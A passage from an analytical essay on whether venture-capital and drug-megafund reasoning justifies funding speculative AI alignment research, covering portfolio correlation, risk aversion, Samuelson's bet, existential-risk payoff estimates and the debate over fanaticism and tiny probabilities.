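DIV's results support staged funding more than they support Karnofsky's willingness to proceed without strong evidence. Duflo and Kremer (2023) attribute the results partly to small initial grants and to randomised trials, which had to show that an idea worked before DIV would pay to expand it. The Center for Global Development reports that projects were more likely to reach many people if they already had supporting evidence, cost little per person and involved an academic researcher. A speculative alignment project will often have none of these advantages.

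### How Open Philanthropy graded its own grants

Open Philanthropy's staff often attach a probability to a specific result, such as a 70% chance that a grantee will reach a milestone within a year. By 2022, Open Philanthropy had scored 743 of its 2,850 predictions. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), so a perfect score is 0. The staff scored 0.217, somewhat better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%, though they were overconfident when they gave a chance of 90% or more.

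This is more than most foundations publish, but it tests whether staff can predict milestones. A grantee can hire the researchers and publish the papers it promised without doing any good.

It was harder to judge how much good the grants did. According to Davis (2018), Open Philanthropy had planned to review each grant in depth but changed its mind. Grants for policy work or for building a field rarely led to a clear success or failure, partly because the funder hadn't expected visible effects within the life of one grant.

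In 2019 Open Philanthropy compared some of its riskier grants with the charities recommended by GiveWell, an evaluator that looks for strong evidence of cost-effectiveness. The grants covered scientific research, criminal justice, immigration, land use and economic policy. *GiveWell's top charities are increasingly hard to beat*, a summary of the review, reports that the grants had produced fewer hits than expected and that many might do less good per dollar than GiveWell's choices. GiveWell's charities had also turned out better than expected.

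Coefficient Giving now lists successes of its own. It was the first major funder of the "Yes In My Backyard" movement, which campaigns for more housing and has since won big changes to planning rules in California and New York City. It funded campaigns that got over 2,700 companies to promise to stop using eggs from caged hens, and it backed David Baker's work on protein design several years before he shared a Nobel Prize. It lists disappointments too. Its research on using genetic engineering against malaria-carrying mosquitoes hasn't yet saved lives, and most of the pandemic funding it advocated never came through.

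The housing grants were in one of the areas that looked doubtful in 2019, so that verdict may have come too early. But a funder can say it's too early to judge any grant that hasn't worked yet. Coefficient Giving chose these examples itself and doesn't report what share of its grants succeeded or what the whole portfolio achieved per dollar.

### Whether research funders pick rising topics

An outsider can at least check whether funders back subjects that other scientists later take up. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, did this for eight funders in Europe and the United States, using a pool of biomedical topics that his own software had narrowed down. For each June from 2017 to 2022, he took the topics in the pool that each funder's grants had named most often, up to 20 per funder. A topic counted as a "champion" if the number of papers on it tripled within about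 three years and reached at least 100 a year.

| Who chose the topics | Share that became champions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| UK Research and Innovation | 35.8% | 27.8–44.7% |
| European Commission | 35.8% | 27.8–44.7% |
| Chan Zuckerberg Initiative | 34.8% | 22.7–49.2% |
| Wellcome | 28.8% | 21.2–37.9% |
| French National Research Agency | 27.4% | 20.1–36.3% |
| US National Science Foundation | 25.8% | 18.8–34.3% |
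| US National Institutes of Health | 20.8% | 14.5–28.9% |
| Gates Foundation | 20.8% | 14.1–29.4% |
| Random choice from the same pool | 22.3% | not applicable |

Only the top three did better than chance by more than the margin of error. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative barely did so, and its sample was small, with most of its champions in one area of biology. Timing may also matter. Of the topics Wellcome funded, 18% of those it had first backed five or more years earlier became champions, compared with 32% of those it had first backed within the past two years. That would fit the idea that earlier bets are riskier, but the margins of error overlap.

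This doesn't show that the funders chose badly. None of them aims to maximise the number of papers on a topic, and a subject can become fashionable without being useful. Gracia searched for exact names, so he missed grants that described a topic in other words. He also has a financial interest, because his company sells lists produced by the software, which picked champions 71% of the time in the same test. Even if a funder had beaten chance, that wouldn't prove it had foresight, since its own money may have made the topic grow.

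### The dispute over science funding

Some reformers want public science agencies to behave more like venture capitalists. Khanduja and Buck, in *Venture Capital Has Lessons for Government and Philanthropy*, argue that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) favours safe projects, takes too long to decide and ties researchers to detailed plans. A venture capitalist backs a person, lets the plan change and makes a fortune from a big success, whereas an official who funds a breakthrough earns the same salary but may face public criticism for a failure. Khanduja and Buck suggest bonuses of perhaps $1 million for officials who spot breakthroughs early, and want Congress to demand that half of all NIH projects fail.

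They cite Katalin Karikó, who struggled for years to get NIH funding for the research that led to mRNA vaccines, and Solyndra, a solar company that went bankrupt after the government had guaranteed its $535 million loan. The government's clean energy loans made a profit overall, but the public mostly heard about Solyndra.

Jeremy Berg, who ran one of the NIH's institutes for eight years, disagreed in *A Reality-Based View of Government Funding of Science*, an exchange with Khanduja and Buck. He said researchers with NIH grants change their plans all the time. The chemist Tom Cech had a grant to find the protein that cuts and rejoins a certain RNA molecule, but discovered that the RNA did this without any protein. He pursued the discovery without asking permission, and the reviewers of his next application were delighted.

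Berg also thought Karikó's story was a poor argument for venture capital. Her ideas took more than 15 years to develop, longer than most venture capitalists would have waited, and depended on discoveries from research unrelated to vaccines. Berg had advised three venture-backed companies and thought their investors were good at bringing technology to market but hadn't done much to advance science.

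Both sides argue mostly from anecdotes, but Berg's point about patience fits the evidence that venture investors come to favour projects they can test quickly and cheaply. Khanduja and Buck have a stronger case that the NIH avoids risk, which Berg largely concedes. He proposes reserving money for risky research, as the NIH already does. They reply that its two main programmes of this kind support about 74 people a year, equivalent to less than 1% of the agency's roughly 9,000 grants. Expanding these programmes would let the NIH accept more failures, as venture capitalists do, without needing a quick sale.

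### Successes that return no money

A venture capitalist who puts $1 million into each of ten companies and gets $50 million back from one of them can invest in 50 more. A foundation that makes ten grants of the same size doesn't get its $10 million back, even if one of them prevents 5,000 deaths, so it has to find the next $10 million elsewhere.

Buck himself raised a version of this objection in 2020, in Inside Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Could Embrace More High-Risk, High-Reward Projects*, focusing mainly on donors' psychology. An investor can subtract losses from gains, but a donor gets only satisfaction and a good reputation, and one success may not make up for the embarrassment of nine failures. He thinks this is why donors who start out wanting to take risks end up giving to universities and hospitals.

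Buck's remedy is for donors to pool their money in a fund that makes many risky grants and publicises its successes. Fast Grants did this during the Covid-19 pandemic, promising researchers money within 14 days. Donors could share the credit for a rapid saliva test and ignore the projects that failed. That may persuade more people to give, but a fund that plays down its failures also makes it harder to learn how often such grants succeed.

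A project that will probably fail is just as worthwhile without financial proceeds, since any lives it saves count the same, but the lack of proceeds removes a form of discipline. Investors who keep choosing badly eventually run out of money, and those who choose well have more to invest. A foundation with a large endowment can choose badly for decades, and an excellent fund can close because its only donor loses interest.

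DIV closed in early 2025, when the Trump administration shut down USAID's work. None of the $281 million in benefits had come back to DIV as cash that could have kept it open. *New fund revives USAID's 'discovery engine' outside of government* (Cheney, 2026) reports that former staff relaunched DIV a year later as an independent charity with $48 million, much less than it had before. Coefficient Giving was the main donor.

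DIV could at least show new donors its trial results and the number of people it had reached. Funding long shots can therefore work without a market, if funders can count the people they help and measure how much each one gains. They can seldom do this with grants for policy work, building a field or speculative alignment research. Funders of speculative alignment research may be right to accept a 90% failure rate, but they could fund it for years without discovering that the true rate was 99.9%. At that rate, Karnofsky's risky $1 million grant would prevent five deaths on average instead of 500.

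## What changes when a funder can make many bets

In 2012, three finance researchers, Jose-Maria Fernandez, Roger Stein and Andrew Lo, proposed a way to fund drugs that most investors find too risky. They began with a hypothetical drug that costs $200 million to develop over ten years and has a 5% chance of success. If it succeeds, its future profits are worth $12.3 billion at the end of those ten years.

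The expected payoff is 5% of $12.3 billion, or $615 million, which is a return of 11.9% a year. For investors who could earn 10% a year elsewhere, the break-even probability is about 4.2%, so the drug is slightly better than their alternative. But they would have a 95% chance of waiting ten years and losing everything.

The researchers proposed a "megafund" that would spend $30 billion on 150 such drugs. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95^150, or about 0.05%. With only one success, investors would get back $12.3 billion of their $30 billion, so they need three to recover their money. On average the fund would have seven or eight successes, and it would have fewer than three only about 2% of the time.

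Pooling leaves the expected return unchanged but makes extreme results less likely. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically differ from their average, drops from 423% a year for one drug to about 35% for the fund.

The lower risk also lets the fund borrow. Nobody would lend to a company with one such drug, because it would have a 95% chance of defaulting. The megafund could promise to pay its lenders $24.6 billion after ten years, which two successes would cover, and the chance of default would be only 0.4%. Pension funds and insurers, which have far more to invest than venture capitalists, could then lend to it.

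John Hull, Lo and Stein later applied the idea to other long shots, such as fusion power, quantum computing and vaccines. In a summary of *Funding Long Shots* for the *Practitioner's Digest* (2019), they say such projects struggle to raise money partly because a fund would need a great many of them to make the risk tolerable, and existing kinds of funds can't easily raise enough for that many. They also wanted to identify which long shots private investors could fund and which would need government support, at least early on.

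*Towards a Framework for a New Research Ecosystem* (Savona, Alberini and colleagues, 2023), which Stein also helped write, puts Alzheimer's research in the second group. It describes this research as a poor fit for a megafund because failure is extremely likely and there are too few different projects to spread the risk. It suggests that such research may need a government agency or another funder with social aims. Speculative alignment research probably belongs in the same group, since successful projects usually produce nothing to sell.

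### When projects fail together

The 99.95% figure holds only if the 150 outcomes are independent. Two drugs that act on the same target may fail for the same reason, as the amyloid drugs for Alzheimer's often did. Correlation measures how strongly projects tend to succeed or fail together, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always have the same outcome.

Suppose a fund splits its money equally among *n* projects, the return on each has a standard deviation of σ, and any two have a correlation of ρ. The standard deviation of the fund's average return is:

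σ√((1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*)

If ρ is zero, this equals σ/√*n*, which keeps falling as the fund adds projects. If ρ is positive, it never falls below σ√ρ, however many projects the fund adds. For 150 projects, it works out as follows:

| Correlation between projects | Standard deviation of the average return | Number of independent projects with the same risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08σ | 150 |
| 0.01 | 0.13σ | 60 |
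| 0.1 | 0.33σ | 9 |
| 0.2 | 0.45σ | 5 |
| 1 | σ | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.1 between project outcomes, a fund with 150 projects is about as risky as one with nine independent projects. However many projects it adds, it will never be less risky than one with ten independent projects.

*Financing Correlated Drug Development Projects*, by Lo and Siah, simulates how correlation between projects would affect a smaller fund. The fund raises $575 million, about half of it from lenders, and buys 23 untested treatments for rare diseases. It pays for trials through Phase II and then sells the drugs that pass.

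| Result for shareholders | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average annual return | 11.9% | 11.0% | 10.3% |
| Chance of losing money | 10.9% | 19.3% | 24.4% |
| Chance of earning over 25% a year | 6.7% | 14.5% | 20.2% |

Correlation made both very bad and very good results more common. The average total profit rose from 3.1 to 4.4 times the shareholders' money, because sometimes many drugs succeeded at once. Shareholders who cared only about that average would have preferred the riskier fund.

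Nobody knows which column is realistic. Lo and Siah searched for historical estimates of the correlation between drug projects, found none and assumed 0.2. They thought this was cautious, because many rare diseases result from faults in single, unrelated genes.

The assumed success rates mattered more than the correlation. When Lo and Siah cut the chance of passing each stage by a tenth, the average annual return fell from 11.0% to 6.7%. Holding many projects protects a fund from bad luck, but it doesn't help if the fund has overestimated every project's chance of success.

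Yang, Debonneuil and colleagues (2016), in *Cancer megafunds with in silico and in vitro validation*, imagined a fund of 150 drugs in which half are "lemons" that can't succeed and the other half have a 10% chance of success, so the average is still 5%. Shareholders earn about 17% a year, with a 5% chance of a loss. If the fund can identify the lemons and replace them with sound projects, shareholders earn about 27% a year and their chance of a loss falls to less than 0.1%. One author works for Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to develop drugs and so might benefit from more spending on screening. But the arithmetic is simple, and it suggests that a funder with many projects still gains a lot from checking each one.

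### A simulated fund for global health

The most ambitious version of the megafund so far is a simulated $12.5 billion fund. In *The Health of Nations Fund*, Cho, Singh and colleagues (2026) spread the money over eight areas of medicine and four stages of development, from untested compounds to drugs in Phase III. They put $2.4 billion of it into royalties on approved drugs, which provide a steadier income, and assumed that lenders would supply 70% of the capital.

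Over 14.5 years, the fund produced about 25 approved drugs on average. Its shareholders earned an average of 12.0% a year and had a 1.5% chance of losing money. That return is similar to what the S&P 500 earned between 2010 and 2024.

These results depend on several favourable assumptions. Cho and colleagues assign the same odds and costs, based on historical averages, to all projects at the same stage and in the same area of medicine. They also leave out management fees. Much of the return comes from borrowing, and without it shareholders would earn 8.4%. If investors valued drug projects as highly as they did in 2021, the fund would have to pay more for them and the return would fall to 8.6%.

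The estimate may be too low because the simulation leaves out part of the advantage of staged funding. The simulated fund buys all its projects at the start and has no rules for dropping a weak one before it fails.

Borrowing benefited shareholders but left patients with fewer new drugs. The fund produced about 29 approved drugs when it borrowed nothing and 23 when it borrowed 80% of its capital, because heavy debts sometimes force a fund to stop before its projects finish. A charity that wanted as many new drugs as possible would therefore borrow little or nothing.

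Cho and colleagues report that nobody has yet launched a pure megafund, although some biotech companies, such as BridgeBio and Roivant, hold many drug projects. They suggest that investors still lack an accepted way to measure the risk of such projects. Lo co-wrote the original proposal, the simulation with Siah and this one, so most of the favourable numbers come from one of the idea's inventors.

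### Whether a good bet needs repeating

Investors want many projects because they're afraid of losing their money. The economist Paul Samuelson argued in 1963 that a bet worth refusing once doesn't become worth taking when someone repeats it, and investors' fear of loss doesn't establish otherwise.

Samuelson offered a colleague a coin toss that would win him $200 or lose him $100. The colleague refused but said he would accept a hundred such bets. A hundred bets would win him $5,000 on average, with less than a one in 2,000 chance of losing money overall.

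Samuelson replied that this was inconsistent. Suppose the colleague has played 99 rounds and can choose whether to play the last. Whatever he has won or lost, he now faces a single bet, and he has said he wouldn't take one. He would therefore rather have 99 bets than 100. By the same reasoning he would rather have 98 than 99, and so on down to none.

Samuelson called the colleague's mistake a fallacy of large numbers. Taking 100 bets instead of one makes a loss less likely, but it raises the largest possible loss from $100 to $10,000 and the standard deviation of the total from $150 to $1,500. Sharing the bets reduces the risk. If 100 people each take 1% of all 100 bets, each still wins $50 on average, but the standard deviation is only $15. A megafund's investors do the same when each buys a small part of the whole fund.

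The argument assumes that the colleague would refuse a single bet however much he had already won or lost. Whelan (2024) notes in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* that Stephen Ross and others found exceptions when that assumption is dropped. A consistent person can turn down one bet but accept a long enough series of them, for instance because winning makes them less worried about further risks.

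The assumption also has strange consequences, as Thoma explains in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019). In the standard theory of rational choice, people refuse favourable bets because each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before. For this to justify refusing a small bet at every level of wealth, the value of an extra dollar would have to fall implausibly fast. Thoma cites a calculation by Matthew Rabin and Richard Thaler that someone who always refuses an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11 would also, to be consistent, have to refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $1 billion.

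Hardly anyone is that cautious. This could mean that the colleague should have taken the single bet, or that the standard theory is wrong about caution. The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a theory in which people may give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. In one version, Samuelson's single bet is as bad as losing $25, and a hundred of them are as good as receiving about $4,000, so the colleague's two answers are consistent.

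### Planning for a lifetime of choices

Thoma argues that Buchak's theory gives people less room for caution than it seems to. People make many risky choices over a lifetime. Someone who considers them all together, makes the best plan and sticks to it will take nearly every small bet with a positive expected value, because the total gains will almost certainly exceed the total losses.

Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, makes a similar argument about helping other people. Suppose 1,000 people have a deadly disease. One treatment has a 50% chance of saving all of them, and the other is certain to save 400. Many people would choose the certain 400. But if health officials face a hundred such outbreaks, always choosing the risky treatment saves 50,000 people on average, while always choosing the certain one saves 40,000. The chance that the risky treatment saves fewer people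 overall is less than 2% (Zhao gives 2.8%, which includes ties).

Few officials will ever face a hundred identical outbreaks, so Zhao doesn't rely on exact repetition. His argument has two steps:

1. Over a long series of different choices, almost everyone would prefer always taking the option with the higher expected value to always playing safe.
2. People should make each choice according to the plan they prefer for the whole series.

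The choices must be independent, and none can have stakes large enough to outweigh the rest. Zhao shows why independence matters by changing Samuelson's example. If one coin toss settles all 100 bets, the colleague either wins $20,000 or loses $10,000, and someone who refuses the small bet has no reason to accept the large one. A foundation that makes 100 grants based on the same untested theory is in much the same position.

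The size of each bet matters too, because independent bets help only a funder who keeps some money back. *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* describes a coin toss that triples the stake on heads and loses it on tails. Someone who stakes everything each time will almost certainly end up with nothing, although their expected wealth rises by half with every toss. After ten tosses, they have about a one in 1,000 chance of holding 59,049 times their starting money, and otherwise they have nothing.

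Wilkinson defends caution against both arguments in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*. He accepts that a long series of choices often pushes cautious people towards the highest expected value, but finds large exceptions, such as when the stakes are very high or someone is near the end of their life. Zhao concedes much of this. Another exception is when the options have equal expected value, as with Karnofsky's two $1 million grants. A cautious donor could prefer saving 500 lives for certain to a 10% chance of saving 5,000, however many times the choice came up.

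Wilkinson's main example also shows that a long shot with a small advantage must be repeated many times before it reliably beats the safe option. A donor can pay $50 to cure one person of blindness, or give the same $50 to a lobbying campaign with a 1 in 100 chance of preventing 101 cases. The campaign is better on average, but only by 1%. Even after 10,000 such donations, it would beat the certain cure only slightly more than half the time, and no alignment funder will make anything like that many grants. Far fewer repetitions are needed when the gamble is much better than the safe option.

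### Donors who care only about the total

Some donors may not need to make many bets to justify a risky one. An investor has good reason to dislike risk, since a second million dollars usually improves someone's life less than the first. Helping other people doesn't lose value in this way, because the thousandth person cured of blindness gains as much as the first.

Zhao imagines a game show contestant, playing for a malaria charity, who can keep $50,000 or take a 10% chance of winning $1 million. If every $5 buys a mosquito net, the safe choice buys 10,000 nets and the gamble buys 20,000 on average. A donor who cares only about the total number of nets should gamble, even if the opportunity never comes again. Zhao adds that this argument won't persuade people who want to be fairly sure of doing some good, and that they aren't obviously wrong.

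Someone who wants that assurance can get part of it from other donors. A person who gives $10,000 to a project with a 2% chance of success will probably achieve nothing. But if 1,000 donors each back a different project with those odds, about 20 of the projects should succeed. Zhao's argument extends to groups like this one, because he asks which rule people would want everyone in their position to follow. Together the donors hold a portfolio, although nobody manages it. It spreads the risk less well if they choose similar projects, which is more likely if they all take advice from the same few grantmakers.

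The appeal to other donors has a further problem in alignment research. Global health grants help different people, so the successes make up for the failures, whereas alignment grants all aim to prevent the same catastrophe, which either happens or doesn't. Zhao's argument excludes cases where one outcome matters more than everything else combined, and many alignment funders believe they are in such a case.

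Disliking risk can be a reason to fund alignment research. People buy house insurance, although it costs more on average than it pays out, because they want protection from the worst outcome. A donor who feels the same way about the future should be willing to pay more than the expected value for a reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A donor who mainly dislikes wasting money may still prefer a cause more likely to succeed.

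### Alignment projects as a portfolio

A drug fund with two equally successful drugs earns twice as much as a fund with one, but if two alignment projects solve the same problem, the second solution may add little to the first. An alignment funder may therefore care most about the chance of at least one success, whereas a drug fund needs its profits to reach a certain total.

Suppose a funder backs 20 projects, each with a 2% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance of at least one success is 33%. Suppose instead that all 20 depend on the same assumption, for example that researchers can learn what an AI system is trying to do by examining its internal workings. The assumption has a 20% chance of being true, and if it is, each project independently has a 10% chance of succeeding. Each project still has a 2% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to 18%.

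Dividing the projects among four separate assumptions, each with the same odds, recovers most of the difference:

| How the projects are related | Chance of at least one success with 20 projects | With 60 projects |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 33% | 70% |
| Four equal groups, each with its own assumption | 29% | 50% |
| All based on one assumption | 18% | 20% |

The average number of successes is the same in every row, 0.4 with 20 projects and 1.2 with 60, but the successes come in clusters when the projects share an assumption. An investor who is indifferent to risk wouldn't mind, because the average profit doesn't change. An alignment funder who needs only one solution loses nearly half the value of the 20 projects, even if also indifferent to risk.

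Funders could easily overlook the connection between the 20 projects that share an assumption, because the correlation between any two of them is only about 0.08.

A funder can also use these numbers to choose the next grant. If 19 projects already depend on the assumption, adding a 20th that also depends on it raises the chance of at least one success by about 0.3 percentage points. Adding an unrelated project with a 1% chance of working raises it by about 0.8 points, roughly three times as much, even though that project is half as likely to succeed. This is a better reason to fund unusual ideas than the failure rate of startups, though it holds only if the unusual idea really has a 1% chance.

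Correlation between projects can also help when a solution needs several parts. Suppose a safe system requires both a way to detect deception and a way to correct it, and a project on each has a 2% chance of success. If the projects are independent, both succeed 0.04% of the time. If they share the assumption described above, both succeed 0.2% of the time, five times as often. A funder therefore needs some idea of whether projects are alternative solutions or parts of the same one.

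Alignment funders can already make a fair number of bets. In February 2026 the UK government announced the first grants from the Alignment Project, led by its AI Security Institute, to 60 projects in eight countries. The programme had £27 million available, so the average grant was at most £450,000, compared with the $200 million that each drug in the imaginary megafund costs. The programme covers subjects as different as computational complexity, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography.

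If each of those 60 projects had a 2% chance of success (an illustrative figure), the table puts the chance of at least one success between 20% and 70%. Where the programme falls in that range depends on what the projects have in common, and their subjects are only a rough guide to that. A cryptographer and a cognitive scientist may both assume that future AI systems will resemble today's. Both projects will also fail to prevent a catastrophe if AI developers ignore the results or if dangerous systems arrive before the research is finished. A funder could ask each applicant what must be true for the work to matter, then limit the number of grants that depend on the same answer.

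## How large the payoff is, and who can check it

A funder has to decide what a success would be worth. In business, that value has a limit. A drug can earn only what patients and insurers will pay before the patent runs out, a mine only what its ore sells for, and a startup can grow no larger than its market.

### The floor under an investor's odds

If the payoff is limited, an investor needs some minimum probability of success to break even. The table shows that probability for each industry, assuming that any success would be as large as one outstanding example from that industry.

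| Bet | Cost | Payoff | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copper prospect that becomes a top-tier mine | $14.3 million | $2 billion | 1 in 140 |
| Sequoia's stake in Google | $12.5 million | $4 billion | 1 in 320 |
| A drug that sells as well as Humira | $200 million | $200 billion | 1 in 1,000 |

In practice, investors need better odds than these, because they have to wait years for the money and because Humira's $200 billion was sales, not profit. Staged funding lowers the probability of success needed to justify the first step, since the first drill holes at the copper prospect cost only $300,000. But larger payoffs can justify worse odds only up to a point, because there is a limit to how large payoffs get. Even if $10 million bought all of a company that grew to be worth $5 trillion, the break-even probability would be 1 in 500,000.

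Investors also find out how large the payoff was. A venture fund can report generous valuations for years, but its investors eventually see how much cash they receive. If a drug company forecasts ten times the sales it achieves, its accounts will show the error.

### Payoffs counted in lives

A donor who wants to save lives can also work out a break-even probability by dividing the lives the money could save elsewhere by the lives at stake. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* estimates that its four recommended programmes, including malaria nets and vitamin A supplements, save a life for $3,500 to $5,500. At $5,000 a life, $10 million saves 2,000 people.

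Donors can instead give the money to charities that GiveWell recommends. GiveWell (2026) directed $427 million to charities in the year to January 2026. Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient Giving and its partner foundation would give $4.5 billion to GiveWell's choices over three years. Coefficient Giving also funds work on AI safety, so it has to decide how much to give to each.

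| What a $10 million project might save | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 1 million people | 1 in 500 |
| Everyone alive today (8 billion) | 1 in 4 million |
| 10^16 future lives | 1 in 5 trillion |
| 10^52 future lives | 1 in 5 × 10^48 |

The floor has gone. Each time someone names a larger payoff, the acceptable odds get worse in proportion, and no market sets a limit.

### Where the 10^16 comes from

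Anyone can look up how many people are alive, although an AI catastrophe might not kill them all. The larger figures are much harder to check. The 10^16 comes from a 2013 paper by Nick Bostrom, who imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for another billion years. If each lived for a century, there would be 10^16 of them. Bostrom concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least 100 million lives.

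Thorstad (2023) calls this misleading in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. To last a billion years, humanity has to survive ten million centuries. For even a one in 100 million chance of that, the risk of extinction can be no more than about two in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million). Yet many people who worry about extinction put the risk this century at 15% to 20%. If later centuries are anywhere near as dangerous, preventing one catastrophe would probably only delay extinction until a later one.

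The effect on the payoff is enormous. Suppose a project prevents extinction this century, and each later century has a billion people and the same constant risk:

| Risk of extinction in each later century | Expected future lives saved | Break-even probability for $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 billion | 1 in 2 million |
| 1% | 99 billion | 1 in 50 million |
| 1 in a million | about 10^15 | 1 in 500 billion |
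| None for a billion years | 10^16 | 1 in 5 trillion |

At a 20% risk per century, the expected future is only four more centuries, and the future lives saved are fewer than the lives of people alive today. Defenders of the larger figures can reply that the present is unusually dangerous and that the risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. They may be right, but their reply requires predicting the risk over millions of centuries.

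Thorstad shows how much such assumptions matter, using a published estimate for a $250 billion programme to reduce the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1%. One of the estimate's three methods put the cost at between 13 cents and $5 per year of life saved. Thorstad added a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes, which raised the cost to between $50 and $200. When he also assumed that the programme would reduce the risk only in the near future, the cost rose to between $250 and $1,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, so with these two assumptions about the distant future, the programme went from being far cheaper than those charities to being more expensive.

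Drug companies also make bad forecasts, but their errors are rarely this large, and the companies can eventually use sales figures to correct them. No donor will live long enough to check a forecast of how many centuries humanity will last.

### Whether the precedent reaches tiny odds

Investors have experience with odds ranging from about even to roughly 1 in 3,000, the low end of the range for mineral projects far from known deposits. Mineral explorers may well lose money at odds that low. A 1 in 4 million chance is more than a thousand times smaller than 1 in 3,000, and a 1 in 5 trillion chance is more than a billion times smaller.

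At the probabilities investors are used to, very different rules lead to much the same decisions. One rule is to always maximise expected value, and another is to do so but ignore any outcome whose probability is below some cut-off. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* lists several proposed cut-offs. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, about the chance of a 56-year-old man dying on a given day, which he thought reasonable people ignored. Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768.

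A fund that followed Buffon's rule of ignoring very small probabilities would make almost the same investments as a fund with no cut-off, because commercial investments rarely have chances that small. Comparing the funds' profits therefore couldn't show which rule was right. But only the fund with no cut-off would back a $10 million project with a one in a million chance of saving everyone alive.

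In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, the philosopher Bradley Monton argues that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, however large the payoff. He sets his own cut-off at 1 in 2 quadrillion, far lower than Buffon's, though he considers the exact level partly a matter of personal judgement. His cut-off would exclude a bet that needed 10^52 future lives to break even, but not one that needed 10^16.

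The opposite view is fanaticism, which holds that any chance of success, however small, beats a certain modest good if the payoff is large enough. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or pay for speculative physics research. The research has a tiny chance of discovering how to run computers on an exotic form of matter, which could support infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100. Wilkinson admits that choosing the research seems wrong to him, but he thinks the alternatives to fanaticism are worse.

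One of the main arguments for fanaticism proceeds by small steps. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023), the devil meets a dying man who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, and the man accepts. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999. Each swap looks good, but after 50,000 of them the man has less than one chance in 10^21 of living past that night.

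To avoid this result, the man must refuse one of the swaps, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Refusing a swap means turning down a vastly larger prize to avoid a tiny drop in probability. One way to justify that is to put an upper limit on how much value there can be. But then, as Beckstead and Thomas point out, helping hundreds of millions of very poor people might hardly matter if enough good things had happened long ago in remote galaxies. Someone who accepts every swap must also prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any finite good that is certain.

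The early swaps resemble choices that venture capitalists regularly make, accepting somewhat lower odds for a much bigger prize. Business never offers the later swaps, so investors' behaviour can't show whether to take them. Wilkinson concedes that refusing a swap at some point may seem a minor drawback, and he relies more on other arguments.

Monton also argues that people live only once, so nobody can repeat a very long shot often enough to expect a success. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of a great many people, so long shots can succeed for everyone together. But humanity can afford only so many bets. If each project costs $10 million and has a 1 in 4 million chance of success, humanity would have to spend $40 trillion to expect one success, or about a third of a year's world output. At 1 in 5 trillion, it would have to spend roughly 400,000 years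 of world output. Wilkinson suggests that the universe may contain infinitely many decision-makers, but humanity doesn't share a budget with the others.

Cut-offs have their own problem, because an outcome's probability depends on how finely one describes it. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of an even chance of ten more happy years. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below any cut-off, and a rule that ignored them all would imply that the chance is worthless. They describe a version of the rule that avoids this by discounting only the most extreme outcomes, but think it still requires too much caution.

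Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a more practical reason for ignoring tiny chances, which is that our evidence is usually too coarse to estimate them. A geologist may have grounds for putting a chance at 1% instead of 2%. It's hard to imagine evidence that would distinguish 1 in a trillion from 1 in 100 trillion, yet a $10 million bet on saving 10^16 lives is worth making at the first odds but not the second.

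So anyone persuaded by Wilkinson has no need of the example of venture capital, and anyone who isn't will get no help from it.

### Which number carries the case

Many defenders of alignment research would say that none of this applies to their work, because they think its chance of success is 1% or 5%. At those odds, a project doesn't need an astronomical payoff. A $10 million project with a 1% chance of success would match GiveWell's charities if success saved 200,000 people.

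One way to test this reply is to count only people alive today and see whether the grant still comes out ahead:

| Chance that $10 million prevents the catastrophe | Lives that must be at stake | Are that many people alive? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40,000 | Yes |
| 1% | 200,000 | Yes |
| 1 in 20,000 | 40 million | Yes |
| 1 in 4 million | 8 billion | Only just |
| 1 in a billion | 2 trillion | No |

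If the grant is worth making without counting future lives, its case depends mainly on the probability of success, and the donor can ignore the debate about future generations. If it is worth making only when future lives count, its case depends on the size of the payoff. The donor then needs to believe something close to fanaticism, the view that a large enough payoff can justify a bet however unlikely it is to succeed.

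A 5% chance of success usually applies to a whole field rather than to one grant. Suppose a field will spend $10 billion and has a 5% chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill everyone. A $10 million grant is a thousandth of that budget, so if each dollar helps equally, the grant adds a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. To pass at those odds, it needs 40 million lives at stake, and about 8 billion people are alive, 200 times as many. The grant would still pass if the field's chance were only 0.1%, or if the extra money did a tenth as much good as the average dollar, but not if both were true.

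The defenders' reply is therefore sound if the whole effort has a 5% chance of success, which is within the range of odds that investors would recognise. But the success of other industries is no evidence for the 5%. The reply also fails if a defender changes the argument partway, starting with a 5% chance and then, when a critic says it is really one in a billion, answering that the future is so large that even one in a billion is enough.

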